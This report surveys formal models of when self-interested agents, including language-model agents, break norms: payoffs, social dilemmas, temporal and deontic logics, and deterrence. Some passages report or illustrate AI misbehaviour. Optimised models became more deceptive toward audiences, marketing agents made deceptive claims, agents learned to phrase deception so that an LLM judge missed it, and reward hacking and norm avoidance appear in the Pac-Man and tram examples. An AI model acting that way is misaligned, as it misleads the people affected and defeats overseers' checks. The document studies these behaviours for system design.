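# Formal models of norm-breaking by self-interested agents in multi-agent AI systems

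## Norms, violations and self-interested agents

A multi-agent system is a set of agents that act in a shared environment. The agents may be programs, robots or, more recently, language models with a goal and some software tools. Designers often govern such a system with norms, which are rules that permit, require or forbid certain actions or outcomes, but that agents are able to break. Some agents gain by breaking them. A formal model of norm-breaking represents this incentive with payoffs and probabilities, so that one can work out when an agent will comply and what would change its choice.

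*Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) models a website where agents post content and a norm forbids abusive comments and copyrighted images. An honest post is worth 1 to its author, and a forbidden post is worth κ, which can be any number greater than 1 (for example, 2). Other agents check some of the posts before they appear. If a check finds a forbidden post, the site discards it and the author gets 0.

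Submitting a forbidden post is a violation even if nobody notices. The gain from violation is the payoff from violating minus the payoff from complying, before any punishment, which here is 2 − 1 = 1. The detection probability, p, is the chance that a check catches the post. The sanction is the loss an agent suffers because it violated the norm, in this case the 2 that the discarded post would have earned. (Some papers, including *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024), also count rewards for compliance as sanctions. Here the word covers only losses.) A forbidden post therefore earns 2(1 − p) on average, which is more than the honest post's 1 whenever p is below one half. Checking also takes effort, so how often self-interested agents will do it is a harder problem, discussed later.

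Alechina and colleagues consider an open system, where an agent facing a fine can leave and come back under another name, so losing the post may be a less feeble punishment than it looks.

The site could also check every post and publish only those that pass, so forbidden content would never appear. This is called regimentation, and it makes violations impossible instead of punishing them. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, credit the distinction to Jones and Sergot and illustrate it with a bank, whose software can keep an account from going into overdraft but can't stop the customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. They add that a constraint no agent can break is less like a norm than a physical law. Because agents can't choose to violate such a constraint, there is no decision to model.

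Moltbook, a social network whose members are all AI agents, roughly illustrates the difference between neglecting a norm and breaking it for gain. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) uses 1.3 million posts collected over 40 days to compare the agents' behaviour with changes in the instruction files that the platform serves them. Rate limits and content filters changed behaviour immediately, but the agents ignored advice to upvote good posts or stay on topic until the platform added it to the checklist they run every half hour. Moltbook pays its agents nothing, so they had nothing to gain by ignoring the advice. This was neglect rather than self-interested deviation, which is a deliberate violation that an agent chooses because it expects to earn more that way than by complying.

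Where agents do compete for a reward, the posting example is not far from current practice. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulate a social media site on which each language-model agent markets a product. Every round, 64 simulated users vote for the posts they prefer, and an agent's reward is its vote count. The agents' prompts contain norms adapted from Meta's advertising policies, including a ban on deceptive claims. Formally, there is a set of norms N and a function V that takes the transcript of an agent's conduct and returns 1 if the conduct violates the norms and 0 if it does not. Enforcement is a separate object. Agents can report one another, and an agent that the mechanism removes earns zero from then on. The separation is worth copying, because a report can be false and a violation can go unreported. (In practice V is another language model, whose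 verdicts agreed with those of a more expensive judge for 81 to 89% of agents, so even the "fact" of a violation comes with some error.)

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to win over audiences in sales, elections and social media. The models became modestly more successful and disproportionately more deceptive, even under explicit instructions to stay truthful. One generated post, for example, gave a death toll of 80 where the source article had reported at least 78. Rule-breaking content can therefore increase success, though the modest improvement suggests a gain well short of the two-to-one in the example.

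### Unintended and deliberate violations

That inflated death toll could be a mistake or a lie, and Alechina and colleagues model the two cases separately. In their inadvertent setting, each post is bad with a fixed probability b, the author is unaware of the problem, and good and bad posts are both worth 1. Because the author doesn't choose whether to break the norm, a harsher sanction would not change b. In their strategic setting, the author chooses which kind of post to submit, and a bad post is worth more than a good one.

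Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish intentional from unintentional violations by what the agent knows. A violation is unintentional if the agent did not know there was a norm to consider. They reserve "disobedience" for intentional violations and use examples to divide it into four types. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments.

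An example of direct violation is a driverless taxi that speeds through a 50 km/h zone, on a dry and empty road, to arrive sooner. It would prefer not to be noticed, and it either expects to escape the fine or considers the fine worth paying. A justified exception looks the same to a bystander, but the taxi is speeding because its passenger has a medical emergency. This taxi would speed with or without witnesses, and it expects the authorities to waive the fine.

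In the example of civil disobedience, activists post images of female nipples on a platform that bans them as explicit content. They do it openly and accept being thrown off, because they want the rule changed. The example of trolling is a privately owned driverless car that always exceeds the speed limit, whatever the limit is. The owner wants to show the world that they are rich enough for the law not to apply to them.

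This report covers direct violation for gain because it responds to incentives. A designer who wants more compliance can raise the probability of detection or the sanction, and either change makes the taxi driver on the empty road less likely to speed. The driver with the sick passenger doesn't care whether anyone is watching, and the activists want an audience. The troll speeds in order to be fined, so a larger fine might well lead to more speeding, and a model that treated the fine as a cost would get the sign of its effect wrong.

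The types are hard to tell apart in practice, since a speed camera would record the two taxis in the same way. Slavkovik and colleagues consider the reasons the agent declares, whether it went public, and whether the evidence supports its story. A violation counts as direct if its excuse or justification fails that check and it shows no clear signs of protest or trolling. That default seems right for self-interested agents, which have a strong incentive to claim an emergency. It also means that a raw count of violations may include some that no sanction would have deterred.

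### Payoffs, equilibrium and social dilemmas

The calculations so far have assumed that a forbidden post hurts nobody. Suppose now that two agents, A and B, run the site together and share the damage from bad posts, a possibility that Alechina and colleagues raise for community websites. Each agent submits one post, and nobody checks the posts. Each forbidden post does 1.6 of damage, 0.8 to each agent (an illustrative figure). The table shows the agents' payoffs, which measure how well each outcome serves each agent, with A's first.

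| | B posts honestly | B posts forbidden content |
|---|---|---|
| **A posts honestly** | 1, 1 | 0.2, 1.2 |
| **A posts forbidden content** | 1.2, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4 |

An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B is honest, A gets 1.2 from a forbidden post and 1 from an honest one. If B posts forbidden content, A gets 0.4 from a forbidden post and 0.2 from an honest one. The forbidden post is therefore A's best response either way, and by symmetry it is B's too. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. The only Nash equilibrium in this table is for both agents to violate the norm, which gives each of them 0.4, whereas each would get 1 if both were honest.

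Situations of this kind are social dilemmas. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, define them by three conditions. The group does better whenever an agent cooperates, each agent may do better for itself by defecting, and everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The payoffs in the table satisfy all three. They add up to 2 when both agents are honest, 1.4 with one violation and 0.8 with two.

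The incentive to break the norm grows with the number of agents. If n agents share the damage C from each forbidden post equally, the author gains 1 from posting and bears C/n of the damage, so the author benefits from violating whenever C is less than n. Yet all the agents would be better off if everyone were honest whenever C exceeds 1. On a site with 1,000 users, a post that does 900 units of damage still leaves its author with a net gain of 0.1.

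*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) separates two motives for defecting. Greed is the wish to do better than mutual cooperation by exploiting a cooperator (1.2 against 1 in the posting table), and fear is the wish not to be exploited (0.4 against 0.2). The table has both, which makes it a Prisoner's Dilemma. Stag Hunt has only fear, so an agent that was sure the others would comply would comply too, and reassurance could be enough. Reassurance does nothing about greed, which sanctions can address.

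A violation need not be a defection in this sense. The taxi on the empty road breaks a norm but, as far as the example goes, harms no one. A model has to specify both the rule, which determines whether an act is a violation, and the payoffs, which determine whether it is a defection.

A table also reduces the situation to one simultaneous choice, whereas real posting goes on for weeks while audiences and moderators react. A Markov decision process models a series of choices by a single agent. In each state of the environment, the agent picks an action, and the state and action together determine its reward and the probabilities of the next state. Yan and colleagues describe a version by Fagundes and colleagues in which a self-interested agent weighs the loss from a violation and the chance of detection at each decision. A Markov game extends the idea to several agents, so the next state and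 everyone's rewards depend on the current state and all the agents' actions. The two-by-two table is the special case with a single state. Leibo and colleagues argue for the richer model on the basis that cooperation is a property of policies, meaning an agent's whole way of choosing actions from what it observes, rather than of single acts.

### From social laws to strategic agents

Research on norms for artificial agents began with the problem of keeping agents out of each other's way, rather than with the temptation to break rules. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) describes a plan to fill a Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No programmer could foresee every encounter, and negotiating at every crossing would leave the robots little time for anything else. Shoham and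 Tennenholtz proposed a social law, a restriction on everyone's behaviour that the designers fix in advance, such as keeping to the right of the path. The law limits what each programmer may do but lets each rely on certain behaviour from the rest.

They proved guarantees for such laws on an n-by-n grid. The crudest law makes all the robots snake around the grid along one fixed loop. No robots collide, and each reaches its goal in O(n²) steps. A looser law, for robots that can sense their immediate neighbours, allows much more direct routes. But the guarantees hold only if every programmer obeys the law, which the paper assumes.

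This is harmless for a keep-right rule, since a robot that drives on the left into oncoming traffic mostly hurts itself. It is more of a problem for the snake law, because a robot whose goal is one square behind it must travel nearly the whole loop, and its programmer might be tempted to let it cut across.

Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, acknowledged that obeying some laws may be irrational when different designers build the agents. He therefore looked for stable laws. Roughly, a law is stable if, as long as the other agent obeys it, no forbidden strategy guarantees an agent more than the permitted ones do. He showed that some encounters have no stable law.

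Tennenholtz's agents judge each strategy by the payoff it guarantees, meaning its worst outcome. On the posting site, such an agent will stay honest even if checks hit one post in a thousand, because the worst outcome of a forbidden post is 0 and that of an honest post is 1. An agent that goes by average payoff would violate the norm at those odds. Whether a law is stable therefore depends on how agents judge strategies, even when the payoffs and checks are the same.

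In *Normative System Games*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2007) found that early models of social laws had left out individual agents' preferences, and so gave agents no strategic reason to disobey. The paper gives each agent a ranked list of goals and treats compliance as a move in a game.

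## Writing a norm so that it can be broken

A model of norm-breaking must state the norm precisely enough to determine whether a given course of events violates it, and must also leave violations possible.

### Forbidden moves in a graph

The simplest representation is a graph whose points are the states of the system and whose arrows are the possible moves. A norm is a set of forbidden arrows. Ågotnes and colleagues use the example of two agents who want a resource that only one can hold. Agent 1 has it in state s and agent 2 has it in state t. The holder can either keep it or hand it over, which makes four arrows. A norm that forbids both "keep" arrows forces the agents to take turns. Formally, if R is the set of all arrows, the norm is a subset η of R, and every state must have at least one outgoing arrow that is not in η.

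An agent violates the norm when it takes an arrow in η, the set of forbidden arrows. Implementing the norm for every agent deletes all of these arrows, which makes violation impossible (regimentation). But each arrow is labelled with the agent that causes it, so we can allow violations by deleting only the forbidden arrows of the agents that comply. If only agent 1 obeys the turn-taking rule, agent 2 can keep the resource forever once it gets it.

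Since each arrow belongs to one agent, this version has no simultaneous moves. *Big, but not unruly* (2014) allows them by listing the forbidden actions for each state and each agent. Rules that depend on past moves are harder to express. "Keep the resource for at most three turns" cannot be written as a set of forbidden arrows, because keeping it on the fourth turn is the same arrow as keeping it on the first. One could split state s into "held for one turn", "held for two turns" and so on, but the graph then grows with every such rule. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016) instead adds a separate normative state, which changes with events and determines what is currently forbidden, and gives an example of an objective that needs it. A list of forbidden arrows also cannot specify sanctions.

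### Conditions, deadlines and sanctions

Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in *Reasoning about Normative Update*, write a norm with four parts: a condition, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline and a sanction. Suppose the posting site requires an author to remove a flagged post by the end of the next day or pay a fine. The norm is (flagged, O(removed), day over, fine), where O stands for obligation. It comes into force when a moderator flags the post and stays in force until the author obeys or violates it, even if the flag later disappears. The author violates it if the post is still up at the deadline. An agent violates a prohibition if it does the forbidden thing before the deadline.

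For an obligation to bring about φ by deadline d, the state that violates the norm is one where

d ∧ ¬φ ∧ (cond ∨ X⁻¹((¬φ ∧ ¬d) S (cond ∧ ¬φ ∧ ¬d))).

Here S means "since" and X⁻¹ means "in the previous state". In words, the deadline is here, φ is not, and either the condition holds now or it held earlier and neither φ nor the deadline has occurred since. (The published formula lacks the X⁻¹. Under the paper's own definition of "since", the deadline would then have to be both true and false in the same state.)

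Whether a state violates the norm depends on how the system got there. A post that is still up at midnight is a violation if a moderator flagged it the day before, but not otherwise, even if the state at midnight is identical in both cases. Alechina, Dastani and Logan therefore evaluate norms on whole histories.

Regimentation becomes a special sanction that removes every history containing the violation. Other sanctions work like fines. A model checker, a program that tests logical properties of a system, can determine whether an agent could reach some outcome without incurring more than a given set of these sanctions. The designer can then see which sanctions an agent would have to incur to reach a bad outcome, but not whether any agent would be willing to incur them.

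Separating the rule from the sanction matters when a designer revises a norm. In *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018) imagine a 10 km road with a 15 km/h limit and a €10,000 fine, where the designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on the road. A car that obeys the limit takes at least 40 minutes, so it can't meet that target. If the designer applied the limit only in heavy traffic, fewer histories would count as violations. Cutting the fine to €5 might relieve the road just as well, but it would do so by raising the violation rate, as more drivers broke a limit that hadn't changed.

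Papers disagree about whether temporal logic, the logic of "always", "until" and "since", suits norms. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) argued that linear temporal logic may not, using a privacy code in which collecting medical data is forbidden unless collecting personal data is permitted. *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* (Alechina, 2016) replied that the paradox in this example came from translating "obligatory" as "always true" and "permitted" as "eventually true". The reply seems right for the formula above, which doesn't use those translations and allows an obligation to be in force while the agent fails to meet it.

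Alechina, Dastani and Logan build the conditions of these norms only from physical facts about the system, so one norm can't refer to a violation of another ("if someone has broken rule 1, then...") unless the physical state records the breach.

### Labels in a Markov game

Learning agents are usually modeled in a Markov game, where a norm is naturally represented as a function that labels conduct. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) defines a norm as a function from an agent's history of states and actions to 0 (compliance) or 1 (violation). In the paper's simulated orchard, one norm forbids stepping onto a square that has apples and lies in someone else's territory, and a single transition is enough to check it. Another obliges agents in the cleaner role to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30%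 polluted, and checking it requires a longer history.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether newcomers can learn a community's hidden norms, labels each transition instead. Its function takes the current state, all agents' actions and the next state, and returns 1 if an agent's move is permitted and 0 if it isn't (the opposite coding, which is easy to misread). Some of its norms depend on the time or on where the agent has already been, such as having to visit a certain zone before sitting down. A transition label can handle these norms only if the state includes the relevant history.

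In NormGym, the sanction signal is 1 minus the label, so every violation is sanctioned immediately. That suits a learning test but leaves nothing for a model of deterrence to explain. A modeller can restore the temptation to violate the norm by subtracting the sanction only when a violation is detected, using a separate random draw to detect each violation with probability p.

A yes-or-no label doesn't convey how serious a violation is or what anyone should do about it. Somebody also has to write the function that assigns the label, which is easy for a polluted river and much harder for a misleading advertisement.

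### What is owed after a violation

Many codes include contrary-to-duty obligations, which are duties that arise only when someone has broken another rule. Any duty to punish a violator is one. Gasparini, Norman and colleagues, in *Severity-Sensitive Robustness Analysis in Normative Systems*, give two more examples from a sea patrol made up of a boat, a drone and a helicopter. The drone must monitor a restricted area, and if it doesn't, the helicopter must. One of the three must intercept any intruder, and if none does, one must report it to headquarters.

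Standard deontic logic, the traditional logic of obligation, handles them badly. It treats something as obligatory if it is true in every ideal world. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, explain the problem with an example from Chisholm:

1. A man ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
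3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

These sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Write g for going, t for telling and O for "it is obligatory that". The obvious translation is Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t and ¬g. The first two imply Ot, because he goes in every ideal world and tells in every ideal world where he goes. The last two imply O¬t. An axiom of the logic rules out being obliged both to do something and not to do it, so the four formulas are inconsistent.

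Other translations avoid the contradiction but make a sentence redundant. If the third sentence becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from Og, because he goes in every ideal world and the conditional is therefore true there. If the second becomes g → Ot, it follows from the fact that he doesn't go. The underlying problem is that ideal worlds contain no violations, so they can't determine what to do after one.

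A later family of logics ranks worlds instead of dividing them into ideal and non-ideal. Going and telling is best, followed by going without telling, then staying at home without telling, and staying at home after announcing a visit is worst. An obligation under a given condition is whatever holds in the best worlds that satisfy the condition. This approach captures the first three sentences, but it doesn't settle which duty binds the man who has stayed at home. He has a duty not to tell if we reason from the facts, but a duty to tell if we reason from his other duties. If we accept both forms of reasoning, the conflict returns.

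Pigozzi and van der Torre also give a two-agent version, in which j should sanction i if i disobeys and should not if i obeys. They note that the paradox disappears, "in a way", once the duties apply at different times or belong to different agents. For example, a robbery comes before its punishment. Models built on histories therefore avoid most of the difficulty, as long as they record the violation.

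Gasparini and colleagues add a ranking of violations by severity, which they deliberately do not derive from penalties. They argue that if robbery typically carries a sentence of six months and murder 25 years, it doesn't follow that one murder is equivalent to fifty robberies. That is surely correct for the designer, but an agent that cares only about time in prison would treat them as equivalent. A model may therefore need both a severity ranking for the designer and a sanction for the agent.

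### Keeping track of repeated violations

*Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) represents each violation separately. Older logics that recorded violations often marked a world only as "in violation" or not, so a second offence changed nothing. The paper's basic expression, Viol(i, a, t_b, t_v, φ) in simplified notation, means that agent a violated norm i at time t_v by bringing about φ, which had counted as a violation since t_b. The time stamp distinguishes two breaches of the same norm by the same agent. A companion expression covers failures to act.

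Violations never expire in this logic, since the past can't change. Comparing a violation's time stamp with the current time shows whether it is new. Two further expressions record whether the agent has repaired a violation and whether the agent has been punished, by counting repairs or punishments against the violations still outstanding.

Violating one norm can activate another. In Mellema and Dignum's example, a norm forbids littering in a plaza. Each violation activates a second norm, under which the agent must repair the violation by picking up the litter before leaving the plaza, or pay a fine. A third norm requires bystanders to call out the litterer, and a fourth requires others to call out bystanders who stay silent. A norm can also apply to violations of itself, which avoids an endless series of such rules.

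In this logic, a tenant can't owe rent for May and June at the same time, because the June obligation begins only when the tenant has paid for May or the May deadline has passed. Someone who throws a can commits two violations, one for throwing the can and one for littering, so anyone who measures compliance by counting violations first has to decide what counts as one act. Mellema and Dignum call their way of linking actions to violations preliminary, and they leave open whether an algorithm can always decide if a formula in the logic is true.

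### Norms in ordinary language

Nobody has a formula for detecting violations of a norm written in ordinary language, such as "do not make deceptive claims", so a judge has to decide each case. In experiments with language-model agents, the judge is often another language model, as in Ye and Steinhardt's simulated marketplace. The reported violation rate is then the rate at which the judge finds violations, which may be quite different from the true rate.

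For illustration, suppose that 50 of 1,000 posts break the norm, and that the judge catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 10% of the 950 innocent posts. The judge then flags 45 violations and 95 innocent posts, so the measured violation rate is 140 in 1,000, or 14%, when the true rate is 5%. About two-thirds of the flagged posts are innocent, even though the judge is right 90% of the time.

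In general, if v is the true rate, s the share of violations that the judge catches and f the share of innocent posts that it flags, the measured rate is

m = sv + f(1 − v), and so v = (m − f)/(s − f).

With the figures above, (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05, which is the true rate. The error also makes improvements look smaller. If a new sanction halves the true rate to 2.5%, the measured rate falls only from 14% to 12%, and a reader might reasonably conclude that the sanction hardly worked.

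The correction assumes that s and f stay the same across conditions, but self-interested agents have a reason to change them. If the true rate is 20% and agents learn to word their deceptive claims more subtly, so that s falls from 90% to 50%, the measured rate drops from 26% to 18% even though the agents deceive just as often. Experimenters should therefore check a sample of verdicts by hand in each condition, including posts that the judge passed. Using separate judges for enforcement and measurement also helps, because any violation missed by a single judge doing both would go unpunished and uncounted.

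### Norm avoidance

Even a perfect check of whether an agent follows a norm's wording would miss some of what the designer cares about. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) discusses a version of Pac-Man that must not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost in self-defence when it is next to one. Eating ghosts also earns points, so an agent that learns by trial and error to maximise its reward has an incentive to go and stand next to orange ghosts, which defeats the purpose of the rule without breaking it.

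Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. A norm is "defeated" when an exception to it applies. An agent fails to comply if it does what the norm forbids, whether or not an exception applies, and it commits a violation only if none does. Avoidance is therefore non-compliance with a defeated norm, where neither of two excuses is available:

- Something other than the agent triggered the exception, and the agent had no compliant way to reach its goal.
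- The agent triggered the exception while pursuing a goal by fully compliant means, and it had no compliant way to reach that goal without triggering it.

As printed, the definition seems to require both excuses, but in the thesis's test cases either one is enough. A car that drives onto the pavement because an obstacle blocks the only road has the first excuse. A tram that waits at a stop to make itself late, because late trams may exceed the speed limit, has neither excuse.

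Reward hacking is a different failure, in which the agent scores well on a faulty measure of success but does poorly at what the designer wanted. The tram does what its designer wanted by arriving on time, but in a way that the speed limit was meant to prevent. Alcaraz notes that an agent could fail in both ways at once.

The remedies in the thesis give the agent several estimates of what each action will lead to, not just an estimate of reward. The agent applies them in strict order and uses each one only to choose among the actions that the earlier ones rate equally. An agent counts as responsible for an exception if it had another action that made the exception less likely. Alcaraz compared three orderings with a plain reward-maximiser on six small environments without any randomness:

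| Agent | What it puts first, in order | Correct cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximiser | reward | 1 of 6 |
| Lex | no violations; no non-compliance after exceptions it caused; reward | 4 of 6 |
| Lex-C | as Lex, but before reward: reaching goals, then complying even where an exception applies | 5 of 6 |
| Lex-O | as Lex-C, but forgives exceptions caused on the way to a legitimate goal | 6 of 6 |

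Lex fails when an obstacle blocks the road but a lawful detour exists, because it may still take the pavement. Lex-C takes the detour. Lex-C and Lex-O differ on the case of a household that uses less shared energy to help its neighbours, and thereby qualifies to buy cheap power from the national grid. Alcaraz thinks the household should be allowed to buy it, but concedes that a reader who disagrees could prefer Lex-C, which would then get all six cases right.

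The six cases combine the same factors that appear in the definition, so the perfect score is evidence that the algorithm implements the definition, but very weak evidence that the definition catches the loopholes agents find in practice. Each case has only one agent, and Alcaraz leaves open whether several agents could trigger exceptions for one another.

A more basic limit is that all three remedies need agents that rank avoiding violations above any reward, and a designer can't impose that ranking on self-interested agents that other people have built. The alternative is to close the loophole in the norm, for instance by denying the exception to anyone who created the conditions for it. This requires a norm defined over histories. Alcaraz doubts that careful drafting will be enough, given how often flaws in software have gone unnoticed.

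A self-interested agent can avoid a norm as well as comply with it or violate it. Suppose eating a ghost is worth 10, the expected sanction for eating one illegally is 12, and manoeuvring next to an orange ghost reduces the payoff by 3 (again, invented figures). Violating yields −2, complying yields 0 and avoiding yields 7, so the agent avoids, and a heavier sanction would not change that choice. If the expected sanction were 2, violating would yield 8 and the agent would violate. Raising the sanction from 2 to 12 would therefore move the agent from violation to avoidance, and the measured violation rate would fall to zero although the agent ate just as many ghosts.

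## Modelling an agent's choice to comply or violate

The ghost-eating agent compared the expected payoffs of its options and chose the option with the highest. Most models of norm-breaking start from that comparison, but they differ in what they include in it. This matters in practice because a fine that stops one kind of agent altogether may have no effect on another.

### The deterrence rule

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than that of anything else the person could do with the same time and resources. (The essay first appeared in 1968. Utility is a number for how much someone values an outcome.) Offenders on this account need not have unusual motives, only different costs and benefits. If Y is the income from the offence, including any thrill, f the punishment in money terms and p the probability of conviction,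 the expected utility of offending is

EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y).

For a risk-neutral agent, which cares only about its average payoff, this reduces to a simple rule. Write g for the gain from violation, p for the detection probability and s for the sanction. The agent violates the norm when

g > p × s.

On the posting site, where g is 1 and s is 2, this gives a threshold of one half for p. This agent's choice depends on p and s only through their product, so a certain loss of 1 deters it exactly as well as a one-in-ten chance of losing 10.

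That equivalence fails for agents that like or dislike risk. Suppose an agent ends up with 9 if it complies and 10 if it violates the norm undetected. One enforcement scheme fines violators 4 with probability 25%, and another fines them 8 with probability 12.5%. The expected fine is 1 under both, so a risk-neutral agent is indifferent between complying and violating. A risk-averse agent with U(x) = √x gets an expected utility of 3 from complying, 2.98 from violating under the small fine and 2.94 under the large one, so the rarer, heavier fine deters it more. A risk-seeking agent with U(x) = x² gets 81 from complying, 84 from violating under the small fine and 88 under the large one. It violates under both schemes, and the rarer, heavier fine makes violating more attractive.

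Becker applied his theory to data on seven serious crimes in the United States, where the probability of conviction, p, usually had more effect on offending than the size of the punishment, s. If the theory is right, offenders must on balance like risk. The data could also mean that offenders misjudge the odds or care little about the later years of a long sentence. An artificial agent may not be risk-neutral either, and one can test this by varying p and s while keeping their product constant.

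Becker's model also has a single variable for everything else that affects the number of offences. It includes the income available from legal work and the person's "willingness to commit an illegal act", and Becker expects more law-abiding people to offend less. The theory therefore allows for a dislike of breaking rules, but it doesn't specify how the agent weighs that dislike against money.

### Norm-sensitive utility

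Fehr and Schurtenberger (2018), in *Normative Foundations of Human Cooperation*, give that trade-off a definite form. Let x be the agent's material payoff, c its contribution to some common project and c* the smallest contribution that satisfies the norm. The agent's utility is

u = x − γ(c − c*)² if c < c*, and u = x otherwise.

The parameter γ is the agent's norm sensitivity. When γ = 0, the agent cares only about its material payoff.

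For example, suppose each member of a group has 20 tokens and can keep them or contribute them to a common pot. Each contributed token returns 0.4 to every member, including the giver, so the giver loses a net 0.6 per token. The norm is to contribute everything (c* = 20), and the agent's γ is 0.05.

| Contribution | Material gain from withholding | Cost of breaking the norm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
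| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 17 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| 14 | 3.6 | 1.8 | **1.8** |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 | 12 | 20 | −8 |

The agent does best by giving 14. In general, it keeps withholding until a slightly larger shortfall would cost as much as it earns, which happens when 2γ(c* − c) = 0.6. Hence

c = c* − 0.6/(2γ) = 20 − 0.6/0.1 = 14.

An expected fine of 0.3 per missing token, such as a 30% chance of paying 1 for each, reduces the net gain from withholding a token to 0.3. The agent then gives 20 − 0.3/0.1 = 17 tokens.

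An agent that follows the deterrence rule gives nothing when there is no fine or when the expected fine is 0.3 per token, because it still gains more by withholding. Once the expected fine exceeds 0.6 per token, it gives all 20 tokens. A designer who tried the 0.3 fine, which is half the threshold, might wrongly conclude that such an agent doesn't respond to fines.

The agent deviates partially because its psychological cost grows with the square of the shortfall, not simply because it cares about the norm. If that cost were proportional to the shortfall, a norm-sensitive agent would also give either 0 or 20. Conversely, a fine that grew with the square of the shortfall would make a purely self-interested agent contribute an amount in between. A contribution of 14 is therefore evidence of norm sensitivity only if the fine is proportional or absent. Fehr and Schurtenberger chose the square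 for simplicity. They say that an agent with a high enough γ obeys the norm perfectly, but if contributions can take any value, no finite γ achieves this without a fine, because the gain from a small enough shortfall always exceeds its psychological cost. If contributions come in whole tokens, any γ above 0.6 is enough.

Many violations are all-or-nothing, such as submitting a forbidden post. The norm term then becomes a fixed amount, k, and the agent violates when g > ps + k. If k is 0.4, the posting site can deter the author by catching 30% of forbidden posts instead of 50%. But an agent with no norm sensitivity and a gain of 0.6 would behave the same way. To tell whether an agent is norm-sensitive, we need to know the gain independently and remove all risk of detection. A purely self-interested agent then violates for any positive gain, while a norm-sensitive one violates only when the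 gain exceeds k.

The norm can also be conditional on other people's behaviour. Fehr and Schurtenberger argue that the usual norm in contribution games is to give at least as much as the others give on average. They use this norm to explain why contributions in experiments tend to start high and then fall. Suppose everyone has γ = 0.05, expects an average of 20 in the first round, and in each later round expects the previous round's average. Everyone gives 14 in the first round, then 8, then 2, then nothing. With the expected fine of 0.3, the contributions are 17, 14, 11 and so on, so the fine slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it.

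Fehr and Schurtenberger call this approach vague about motives and list several that could underlie γ. People may dislike disapproval, want a fair outcome, wish to repay kindness, feel guilty about disappointing others, or want to think well of themselves. The formula does not distinguish between these motives, but they lead to different predictions. Someone who dislikes disapproval may behave better in front of a witness who has no power to punish, whereas someone protecting a self-image should behave the same when alone.

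### Ranking motives instead of adding them up

A different tradition in software engineering builds agents from beliefs, desires and intentions, where an intention is a goal the agent has committed to. The BOID architecture adds obligations as a fourth component. *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre, 2005) describes each component as a set of if-then rules. On the posting site, an obligation rule might produce "post honestly" and a desire rule "post the forbidden picture". These outputs conflict, and a priority order determines which becomes a goal.

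Beliefs always come first, which rules out wishful thinking. Obligations, intentions and desires can be ranked in six ways. An agent is "selfish" if its desires override its obligations, "social" if the reverse holds, and "stable" if its intentions override both. Three of the six orders make the agent selfish, including one that puts intentions first, then desires, then obligations. An agent with that order would break a rule to satisfy a desire but would still carry out an earlier decision to comply.

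A selfish agent violates an obligation whenever it conflicts with a desire, however small the gain or large the fine. A designer can represent a fine as a belief ("if I post this, I will pay") together with a desire not to pay, but must then rank that desire against the desire to post. Fines of €5 and €10,000 have the same effect unless the designer writes a different rule for each. Social agents are limited in the opposite way because, as Yan and colleagues point out, they always fulfil their obligations, which amounts to regimentation inside the agent.

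Other architectures make the decision depend on sanctions. Criado, Argente and colleagues (2013), in *Human-inspired model for norm compliance decision making*, review strategies by López y López. A "fearful" agent obeys every norm that carries a sanction, an agent under "pressure" obeys only if the sanction would harm its goals, a "greedy" agent obeys norms that carry a reward, and a "rebellious" agent obeys none. These strategies are easy to program, but a fearful agent would obey a norm even if the fine were trivial and the chance of detection negligible.

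Criado, Argente and colleagues, in *Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance*, replace the fixed ranking with degrees between 0 and 1. One component of the agent tracks the norms in force, and another selects which to follow. For an "egoist", a norm scores 1 if the agent already wants what the norm demands and 0 if it doesn't. The architecture then averages this score with the agent's certainty that the norm currently applies, and turns the result into a desire to comply. Oddly, this can give an egoist a desire to obey a norm that does nothing for it. If the agent is 90% certain that an unwelcome obligation applies, equal weights give a moderate desire to comply of (0.9 + 0)/2 = 0.45, unless a later check for coherence removes the norm.

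The 2013 model handles unwelcome norms better. Its running example is a navigation assistant that plans routes for a driver, who may want to save time by breaking a traffic rule. The agent scores compliance from −1 to 1 on each of three factors: self-interest, the rewards and sanctions it expects from others, and emotions such as shame. Its willingness to comply is the average of these scores, weighted according to its personality. The agent forms a desire to comply if its willingness is above a threshold θ, forms a desire to violate the norm if it is below −θ, and ignores the norm if it is in between.

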